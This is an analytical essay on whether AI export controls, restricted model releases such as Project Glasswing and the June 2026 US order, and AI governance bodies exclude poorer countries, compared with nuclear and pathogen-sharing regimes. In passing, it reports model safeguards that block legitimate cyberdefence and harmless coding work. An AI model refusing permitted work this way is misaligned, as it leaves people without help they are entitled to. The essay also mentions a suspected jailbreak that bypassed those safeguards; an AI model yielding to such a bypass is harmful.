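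The Commerce Department has since focused on selling American AI abroad. In October 2025 it launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" packages of the technology to foreign countries. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* lists its aims as American leadership and less foreign dependence on technology from adversaries. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited companies to submit proposals between April and June 2026. The program sets no new national caps, so it doesn't amount to the replacement rule the department had promised.

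Despite the reversal, the two policies have much the same goal. The Biden White House wanted to make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and the export programme tries to achieve this by selling American systems abroad. A country that could not get enough chips under the Framework may now get a whole system, but it will probably depend on American companies either way. Buyers receive something valuable, so the one-way-value condition is only partly met. Whether the bargain is extractive depends on how realistically a buyer could refuse it, which differs between the United Arab Emirates and Malawi.

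### Project Glasswing

Goel reports in *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, most of them American. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere soon asked for access, or at least for briefings on the weaknesses Anthropic had found.

On 2 June Anthropic said it would add 150 organisations across more than 15 countries. The Financial Times, which Goel cites, named 14 countries, relying on anonymous sources: India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan and South Korea. Adding the United States and the United Kingdom makes 16, so the list may well be complete. If it is, India was the only country in the Global South to get in, and Africa, Latin America and Southeast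 Asia had no members. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the members.

Anthropic said it chose its partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Nationality was not part of the stated reason. This is a sensible way to use scarce access if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it works against small countries. Only four African states have more than 100 million inhabitants, and a failure of Zambia's entire electricity grid would affect far fewer people than that. The estimate was not an entry requirement, but anyone who selects for the number of people affected will mostly pick companies with customers all over the world, and most of those have their headquarters in rich countries.

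Those excluded from the programme still get some indirect protection. Microsoft, Apple and Oracle were among the early participants, and SWIFT, the international bank payment network, joined in June. When Microsoft fixes a weakness in Windows, a clinic in Lusaka benefits as soon as it installs the update. But a Zambian ministry that wrote its own tax software gets nothing from this, because nobody in the programme has reason to examine that code. Anthropic said it would next prioritise more operators of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety-testing organisations around the world. Of these, the open-source maintainers may be the most useful to poor countries, since governments and small companies everywhere build on their software.

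Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. The rest of the world therefore had a short wait to use one for translation, teaching or ordinary programming. The gap remained for cyberdefence, because Fable 5's safeguards block much of the work that makes Mythos useful to a security team. An engineer at a Nigerian bank could now use the public model, but its safeguards could still block a search for weaknesses in the bank's own software.

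Judged by the three conditions, Glasswing clearly denies the excluded countries a say. But it takes little from them, and Anthropic never suggested that Africans or Latin Americans were not competent to use the model, so "exclusion" describes this better than "colonial pattern". The exclusion could still do serious damage if attackers obtained a comparable model before these countries had secured their systems.

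### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Indian organisations learned that they would join Glasswing, the US government barred every foreigner from the programme's newest model. This was three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's letter to Anthropic cited national security but gave no details of the concern, which Anthropic took to be the suspected jailbreak. The order took effect immediately, and Americans lost access too because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

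The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned clients that the problem extended beyond chatbots to sales software or coding tools that a company may have built the model into. If a foreign employee in Chicago uses these tools, that can count as an export.

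Access came back in stages, first to Americans. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

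The US government attached conditions when it lifted the restrictions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In public, Lutnick said that the review had served to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*), so a foreign customer could fairly ask how much of this was about safety.

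Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could produce the same results. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that no American order could have withdrawn. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, it added a filter against the reported bypass, even though this meant refusing more harmless coding requests. It says the US government's testing centre considers both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

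Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An African bank left out of Glasswing might ask the same of Anthropic, which set and applied the selection criteria itself.

The reactions on record come mostly from rich countries. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to run and govern the AI it depends on without another state's permission. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' leading products with little warning. In the same month, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners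 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

The order also shut out rich allies, so it is weak evidence of a North-South divide. It does show that one US department could withdraw a product worldwide in one evening, and that the department then let American organisations back in before anyone else.

### Unserved, or unable to pay

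A company can also keep people out by never offering its service in their country. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the places they serve, and people elsewhere can't legitimately open an account, however much they are willing to pay. A country may be missing because of American sanctions, its own government's laws, worries about misuse, or because the company expects few customers there. These reasons deserve different responses, since a foreign state decides on sanctions, whereas a company can easily revise its own judgement about expected sales. The effect on a student in an unserved country is the same in each case, and the company does not have to tell her which reason applies.

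Lack of money keeps out far more people than either laws or company lists. If an advanced GPU costs $30,000, the 1,700 chips a buyer could import each year without a licence under the Framework would cost about $51 million, before the building, the electricity and the engineers. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. Few universities in poor countries could have spent enough to reach the limit. Filling a national cap of 50,000 chips would have cost about $1.5 billion at the same price. Repealing the Framework changed almost nothing for Malawi, though the Framework would have mattered to India, Brazil and the Gulf states, which had the money or the ambition to exceed the cap.

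Gupta and Reddie's phrase "enforced technological underdevelopment" therefore fits some countries much better than others, because it applies only to a country that would have built or bought more if the rule had allowed it. In most of the poorest countries outside Tier 3, something other than the rule was already preventing the purchase.

But the barriers of law and poverty overlap. The Framework would have required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, even if they found cheaper land and electricity in Africa. It also required buyers in Tier 1 to promise not to rent out their chips to companies from outside the tier for training the most capable models. Developers who can't buy chips usually rent them, so this rule would have closed the cheaper route for an Indian or Nigerian developer who wanted to train such a model. The White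 House said it wanted to keep "frontier training at home".

### Does withholding amount to domination?

Critics can use these cases to argue that withholding advanced chips and models is domination, a more careful charge than "colonial". The technology matters for a country's defence or development, and the people who withhold it do not answer to those they refuse, or offer them reasons or an appeal. Those refused are therefore subject to a power that someone else can use at will, which is how domination is usually defined. They remain subject to it even after access returns. In his letter, Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls, so the short duration of the June shutdown is a weak objection to this argument.

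How much it matters that a model is withheld depends on the model and who wants it. It matters most with Mythos and cyberdefence. Anthropic claims that Mythos finds and exploits weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts, and foreign banks and regulators have asked for access, presumably because they think it important. It matters less with Fable 5. A clinic or school that lost access in June could use Opus 4.8, which had been close to the best available model only weeks before. For most purposes, using a slightly older model for nineteen days is an inconvenience, though it is worse for a company that had just rebuilt its products around Fable 5.

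Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the claim further. They usually trail the best closed models by months rather than years, and once a ministry has its own copy, no official in Washington can switch it off. The Framework did not restrict published weights, and it exempted any closed model that needed no more training than it would take to match the best published one. As open models improved, more capable closed models would have become exempt too. But someone still has to provide the chips to run a downloaded model, and a lag of a few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where attackers exploit weaknesses that have been discovered but not yet fixed.

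The claim about accountability is stronger. The June order treated allies no better than anyone else, as its defenders can point out, but the Commerce Department is still not accountable to the British or Kenyan government. Governments do differ in what they can do about this. Britain's AI safety institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, and European governments can afford to look for alternatives. India has bargaining power as a large market, and its governments remember being refused nuclear technology. Zambia has few comparable options, so the same order leaves it more exposed.

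The Framework did allow outsiders a little influence. The White House mentioned ten months of discussions that included foreign allies and partners, and the department invited public comments until 15 May 2025. Companies had to start complying that same day, so commenters could at best have changed a rule already in force. Tier 2 governments could negotiate for a larger cap, but they had to adopt American policies in return.

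The three cases also differ in whether anyone gave reasons and whether those excluded could appeal. The Framework had a published text, exact numbers, a stated purpose and a procedure for licence applications, so a government that disliked its place in Tier 2 at least knew the rule. Anthropic explained the general basis on which it chose Glasswing partners, but an organisation it passed over had no outside body to appeal to. The June order was the worst of the three. Even the company that had to carry it out did not get a detailed explanation, and its foreign customers had no standing in the matter. The charge of domination holds that access is controlled "at will", and most of the support for that comes from this order. A right to notice and appeal would partly answer the charge without giving anyone a dangerous model.

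The best reason to withhold a model is that some abilities are dangerous to spread. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals would have had it on the same day as hospitals, which are slower to act. Releasing weights is riskier still, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. That comparison is hard to reconcile with putting Fable 5 back on sale the next morning, but the case for giving defenders first access to a tool for breaking into computers doesn't depend on it. Poor countries with few security engineers have as much to gain as anyone from delaying wider release.

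A model's danger can justify withholding it, but it doesn't determine who should be refused. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would work just as well for a criminal in Texas as for one in Moscow. On paper, the June order let the criminal in Texas keep access and took it from a hospital in Leeds. If the government was worried about foreign intelligence services, as Sobhan reports, nationality is at least relevant, though a ban on all foreigners is far broader than needed to stop a few governments. A simpler explanation is that export controls were the most readily available legal power, and they work by separating Americans from foreigners. If so, the ban didn't reflect a judgment about whether Kenyans or Britons could be trusted, and who lost access depended on the law's categories rather than an assessment of the danger.

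## What nuclear and pandemic controls did to the countries outside them

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, like the one the CIA director made on the day the June controls ended, are common in AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, many of them looking for ways to control a dangerous technology. Critics who say that AI safety rules "reproduce" a colonial pattern also depend on that history, because they imply that powerful states have cited danger to justify unequal rules before, and that this harmed the countries given the worse terms. Nuclear weapons and pandemic viruses are good tests of that claim because the nuclear regime kept a technology from most countries, while the pandemic regime asked poor countries to hand something over.

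### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other country could join only as a non-nuclear state, so West Germany got the same status as Nigeria.

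Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states promise not to make nuclear weapons, receive them, or seek help in making them. Article III requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. It does not require this of the five nuclear powers.

They got two main promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits countries that have the technology to helping others develop it, with attention to the needs of poorer regions. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race "at an early date" and nuclear disarmament. Inspectors can find out whether a country has broken Article II, but Article VI has no deadline or inspectors, and under Article VIII each of the five can veto any amendment that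 would add them.

The non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have mostly kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Of today's nine nuclear-armed countries, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes that failed.

The promise to share peaceful nuclear technology has had mixed results. The IAEA has helped poor countries with radiotherapy and crop breeding, and Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa all run nuclear power stations. The dispute is over uranium enrichment, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper and not a neutral source, complains that non-nuclear states are distrusted when they exercise their Article IV rights. Iran has given others reason for distrust by enriching uranium to near weapons grade and keeping inspectors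 out of the sites that the United States bombed in 2025. But some of the sites that American and Israeli forces attacked were under IAEA safeguards, and Israel has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty.

The nuclear powers' record on disarmament is the worst part of the bargain. They made deep cuts after the Cold War, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). But the number deployed on missiles and aircraft rose by 100 in the latest year, to 4,012, as The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* reports. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Three months later, negotiators at the NPT's review conference dropped from their draft a direct call for talks on a successor, according to Geo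 News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

The conference failed anyway, as the previous two had. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the failure largely to a fight between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran, which doesn't fit a simple story of North against South. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026) still found disagreement about disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

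*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the NPT and the IAEA together as one of the two strongest precedents for binding AI rules, describing a system whose rules are agreed, enforced and verified. That description fits Article II of the NPT, which bars non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but not Article VI, which commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) is more sceptical of the regime, because states with nuclear weapons or Security Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

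### The suppliers and "nuclear apartheid"

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London to agree on what they would sell and to whom. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members decided to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities.

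Buyers had no vote on these rules. The suppliers could agree among themselves not to sell an enrichment plant even to a country that had kept every promise in the NPT. They defended this by arguing that India had just shown how peaceful help could lead to a bomb. The Group now has 48 members, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, so it is no longer purely a rich countries' club. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from the 1992 rule, even though India still had not signed the NPT. Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons could reasonably wonder what they had gained by doing so.

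A columnist in Deccan Herald called the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models "déjà vu" and wrote that each earlier denial of technology had eventually pushed India to develop its own.

The best-known attack on the system came from inside the Indian government. Jaswant Singh, who advised the prime minister responsible for India's five nuclear tests in May 1998, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five recognised nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence would fail in South Asia if it worked in the West. He complained that the NPT's members had made those powers' arsenals permanently legitimate by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. By his account, an ally's nuclear weapons protected most other countries, except those in Africa and southern Asia. He called these double standards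 "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

The double standard he described is hard to defend, but his complaint could support either disarmament for everyone or a bomb for India. India had asked for universal disarmament for decades before it chose the bomb. Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock* ridicules the idea of fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb, points out that Indian doctrine had always called deterrence "abhorrent", and argues that the threat to India had been shrinking. Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests partly to a "widespread public thirst for international recognition". If that is right, second-class status helped cause the spread of weapons that the rules were meant to prevent.

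In *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (1991), the American anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined how Westerners talk about Third World countries that want the weapons the West already has. His *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999) set out four reasons Western experts gave for keeping the bomb from these countries: they were too poor to afford it, deterrence between them would be unstable, they lacked the skill to keep weapons safe, and their governments were too immature to be trusted. Gusterson showed that each reason also applied to the nuclear powers. The United States had paid for its arsenal while many of its citizens were poor, had come close to war with the Soviet Union by mistake, and had dropped hydrogen bombs by accident. He attributed this double standard to "orientalism", Edward Said's term for the Western habit of imagining the East as its own irrational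 opposite. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* describes a later study by Runa Das, who found that American officials still cast India as potentially irresponsible after 2001, when the two countries were becoming partners.

Gusterson's argument discredits a reason for excluding particular countries from having nuclear weapons, but it does not show that another nuclear arsenal would be safe. If anything, his list of American accidents is evidence that no country should have one.

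### What the outsiders gained

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were six by then, counting India but not Israel's undeclared arsenal, and there are nine now, including Israel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. The weapons are also expensive, and American protection made them less attractive to Japan and West Germany. But a state deciding whether to build a bomb has to guess what its neighbours will do, and inspections make that guess much less frightening. Brazil, for example, benefits from Argentina's restraint regardless of what the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers do.

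Many Southern governments also wanted stricter rules than the NPT's. In 1967, before the NPT existed, Latin American states signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from their region. The South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia followed with their own bans. The African campaign began as a protest after France, a colonial power, tested its first bombs in the Algerian Sahara in 1960. In 2017, 122 states, most of them from the Global South, voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons everywhere, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. So the most common Southern complaint about non-proliferation has been that the rules let five countries keep the bomb. Singh's demand for equal access was a minority position, though India's size made it important.

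On the three-condition test, the NPT shows at most part of a colonial pattern. Outsiders had some say in its terms. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the core of the text, but eight non-aligned countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Nigeria, took part in the negotiations and helped to secure the promises in Articles IV and VI. A state could refuse to join, as India did, or leave on three months' notice, though leaving is risky for a country with powerful enemies. Non-nuclear states also benefited, since they gained security from one another's restraint. The cut-off date, however arbitrary, was not a judgment of any country's competence. The evidence that people thought the excluded countries unfit comes from how Western experts defended the treaty.

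The Nuclear Suppliers Group does worse on the first condition because sellers made the rules for buyers. But as with the treaty, the rules made a buyer's neighbours more secure.

### Indonesia's influenza samples

For decades, countries sent influenza samples to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), which identified new strains and passed them to vaccine makers for free. By late 2006, Indonesia was at the centre of an H5N1 bird flu outbreak that killed most of the people there known to have caught it. The government then learned that an Australian company had made an experimental vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Nobody had asked for Indonesia's consent, although WHO's own guidance required it. In a pandemic, most doses would have gone to rich countries with advance contracts, and Indonesia could not have afforded what remained.

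Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples and claimed sovereignty over viruses found in the country. This was dangerous for everyone, Indonesians included, because scientists could no longer tell whether the virus was becoming better at spreading between people. Supari also suggested that American laboratories might turn samples into weapons, which made her easier to dismiss. But she was right in her main complaint, that the network treated a virus from a poor country's hospital as common property and the vaccine made from it as a company's private property.

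The one-way-value condition fits this arrangement better than it fits anything in the nuclear regime. The no-say condition was partly met, because Indonesia belonged to WHO but had little control over its own samples. The unfitness condition was not met, because those who pressed Indonesia to share argued that the danger was urgent, not that Indonesians were incompetent. "Extractive" therefore describes the old network better than "colonial" does, though imperfectly, since Indonesia could refuse.

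The refusal worked after four years of talks, when WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to promptly share viruses with pandemic potential. Companies that want the samples must sign a contract and choose at least two commitments from a list. A vaccine maker can, for example, donate at least 10% of its output during a pandemic, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Together, companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year, which is half its running costs.

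This deal replaced charity with contracts, but it covers only influenza, and its vaccine pledges take effect only in an influenza pandemic, the last of which began in 2009. No similar deal covered coronaviruses when COVID-19 arrived, and rich countries bought most of the early doses. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant, and other governments responded by banning travel from the region.

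### An unfinished annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the principle to other diseases. It aims for manufacturers to give WHO access to 20% of their output in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The details depend on an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing annex* explains that countries must finish the annex before they can sign or ratify the agreement.

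WHO member states missed the May 2026 deadline for agreeing on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want companies and researchers to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. A laboratory can now design a vaccine from a downloaded sequence without a physical sample, so if downloads are anonymous, nobody can hold the user to a contract. Open databases help scientists work quickly, but under this proposal developing countries would have a duty to share without any guarantee of a vaccine in return.

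At the September session, negotiators were still working out how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, including whether to exclude influenza. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes the mood as calm and says delegates saw no reason to rush. After another session in November, governments aimed to finish by the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026).

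Developing countries have a say in this process because they can hold up the whole agreement. The contracts will determine whether both sides receive something of value. The delay also does harm, and if a pandemic comes before it ends, poor countries will probably bear most of that harm.

### Where AI differs

Nuclear history is an imperfect guide to AI, and the differences don't all favour the same side of the argument. The most important difference for poor countries is that AI has far more civilian uses. A country without nuclear weapons can still have electricity and hospitals, and Article IV assumes that the peaceful technology can be separated from the bomb. A frontier model that finds weaknesses in software can also repair it, teach children or translate. Withholding the model takes away all these uses, so a rule as strict as Article II would harm an excluded country much more in AI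 than it did in nuclear technology. Hatz reports that some researchers hope to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart, which would allow narrower rules.

AI is also easier to copy. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and years of work, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in hours. This strengthens the argument for keeping dangerous weights secure, but it also makes a permanent monopoly less likely, since open models tend to catch up. The sequence dispute is a closer parallel than the bomb because in both cases the valuable thing is a file, and safety conditions and payments are hard to enforce once people can download it anonymously.

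Private ownership complicates any bargain. The NPT's five nuclear powers owned the weapons they promised to negotiate away. Companies own most frontier AI models and would not be parties to a treaty, so a government that promised to share or restrain the technology would first have to bind its own firms. The influenza framework is a more useful precedent here because WHO signs contracts directly with manufacturers.

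Verification is also harder for AI. IAEA inspectors measure radioactive material, but software leaves no comparable trace, and dangerous models can be trained in ordinary-looking data centres. Several of the works Hatz reviews therefore propose tracking advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a few suppliers. One, by Mauricio Baker, argues that this could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification, provided governments prepare the methods early. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that even the IAEA relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover Iraq's nuclear programme. A regime for chips would probably need similar help, which would give countries with large intelligence services more influence over who gets accused.

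Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do. That makes unequal rules harder to justify to the people they exclude. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see AI proposals the same way if they preserve one country's lead. Another proposal in Hatz's review, "NPT+", would limit who has advanced AI but also set rules for its use and give everyone else a share of the benefits.

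Poor countries would have to bargain for such terms. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that these countries have more influence than most AI researchers assume. They cite negotiations on climate and drug patents in which developing countries changed the terms of debate, and the data centres and human feedback that AI developers may need from countries like India. The Indonesian case partly supports their argument, but Indonesia had a virus strain that vaccine makers could not get anywhere else. An AI company that loses a data centre or contractor in one country can usually find another elsewhere.

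## Who has a say in AI safety decisions

Indonesia gained more from its power to withhold influenza samples than from its membership of the World Health Organization. Counts of "participating countries" in AI governance don't show that difference, because a country whose minister read out a short speech counts the same as one that could have stopped the decision.

Inclusion can be divided into four degrees. A government is *present* if it can attend. It is *heard* if the others have to respond to what it says, for instance by changing an agenda or a text. It has a *vote* if its choice counts towards the decision. It can *block or leave* if it can stop the decision, or escape its effects without losing more than it can bear. The no-say condition of the colonial test depends mainly on the last two. The value of each degree depends on what the body decides.

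| Body or decision | Who takes part | What most Southern governments get | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | A hearing | Nothing binding |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | A vote on who sits on it | Reports on the evidence |
| AI Impact Summit, India | More than 80 governments endorsed the declaration | A hearing, and the choice not to sign | Voluntary aims |
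| International network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | Nothing, except for Kenya | Guidance on testing models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | 38 signatories | A vote, if they join | Training, joint projects, common standards |
| White House accord | The US president and six companies | Nothing | Companies' internal controls and audits |
| US–China AI dialogue | Two governments | Nothing | Talks on AI risks |

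### From seven and 118 to the present

The best-known count of countries' participation in AI governance comes from *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024), the final report of a UN advisory body on AI. The body sampled seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, most of them in the Global South, were party to none. The first figure is weaker evidence of exclusion than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers and only G7 countries could have been party to all seven. The second is stronger evidence, because those 118 countries make up three-fifths of the UN's members.

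More governments have taken part since then. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of these summits held in the Global South, and more than 80 governments endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. Hosting also gave India some control over the agenda. The organisers put much more emphasis on development and access to AI than Bletchley had, though the previous summit, in Paris, had already dropped "safety" from its title. The New Delhi declaration is voluntary, and endorsing it gave governments no power over developers or other governments.

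That same month the UN General Assembly voted to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States strongly objected. It lost by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay on its side. This is a rare case in which Zambia's vote on AI counted as much as America's, and the majority overruled the country with most of the leading developers. But the vote decided only who would sit on the panel. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, and no more than two may share a nationality. They assess evidence without prescribing policy.

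### The testers' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the international body most closely involved in safety testing, and it has one of the narrowest memberships. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later, in San Diego, its members renamed it and made Britain its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, attribute the name change to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

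Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Counting every EU state, they cover 35 countries, with one in Africa and none in Latin America or South Asia. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the members as "representing major global economies", a description that fits Kenya poorly.

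The network cannot stop a release or demand a model from a developer. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice in testing. Guidance can still matter a lot, because companies may end up running the institutes' standard tests everywhere.

Kenya has been in the network from the start. At the San Francisco meeting, its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, argued that shared work would "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The members agreed there on six principles for assessing a model's risks, including transparency and reproducible results. A Kenyan official was therefore at least heard on how the institutes would work.

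Kenya lacks the means to use its place in the network. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), a member of the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, says the country needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, run independent tests and contribute benchmarks. So far it has a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which its Communications Authority supervises new AI applications. Joining the network doesn't provide access to models either, so a Kenyan tester who wanted to examine one before release would still have to ask the company. Orembo partly blames Southern governments outside the network, which she thinks deny themselves a chance to shape the agenda, though a country with no testing body would have little to contribute.

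### A hearing in Geneva

Every UN member could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that every nation needs a seat at the table. The organisers had framed the safety session around interoperability, meaning how to make national rules compatible. In doing so, they assumed that countries already agreed on what safety is.

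Several Southern delegates disputed this at the session. By Orembo's account, Pakistan's delegate said that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards, and South Africa's delegate asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about AI's risks. Whoever owns the computers runs most of the tests, so a country without them has to argue from other people's results even if it attends every meeting. Giving that country a vote would not fix this, and the problem would remain even if the existing standards were lawful and well meant.

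Nobody in Geneva had to act on these remarks, because the Dialogue doesn't make binding rules. Its next session is in New York. Orembo thinks the first session was a success but found it had limited capacity and too many competing agendas. She expects the secretariat to rely on background work by outside participants between sessions, which will probably favour governments and organisations that can pay people to write papers.

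Campaigners had even less of a formal role than the smaller governments. In a joint statement, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance called on the Dialogue to commit to ending "AI extractivism", holding companies to account along their supply chains, writing data rules that serve global equity, investing in public computing power, and applying "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which every country has duties but richer ones carry more of the burden. The groups also claim that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. If that is roughly right, governments would still need a way to bind those companies even if every country had an equal vote in Geneva.

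### Decisions taken by very few

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. People in most countries use these companies' chips or models, but no other government signed. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it may change very little. If it does change what the companies check for, officials in other countries, such as Bangladesh, will find out when the products reach them.

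A few days earlier, the American and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue on AI. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, a commentary in The Business Times, describes the dialogue as a pragmatic effort to put guardrails around a technology war. Other countries would benefit if the two governments prevented a serious accident, much as they benefited from American and Soviet arms control, but they would have had no part in deciding which accidents the two should discuss.

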